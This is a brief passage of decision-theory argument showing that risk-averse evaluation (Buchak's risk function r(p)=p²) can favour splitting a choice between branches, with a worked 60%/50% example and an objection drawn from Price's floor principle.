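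Risk aversion about shared facts can therefore be a reason to split a decision between branches. Policies A and B, for example, have independent 60% and 50% chances of success. With r(p) = p², using A everywhere is worth 0.360 and an even split is worth 0.365. The split is better when the exponent is above about 1.9, which is within Buchak's reasonable range.

If failure leads to misery worth −1 instead of extinction, the ranking stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit of value. But the chance that some branches are miserable then rises from 40% under A to 70% under the split. Anyone who accepts Price's principle that no descendant should fall below a certain floor would count that heavily against splitting.
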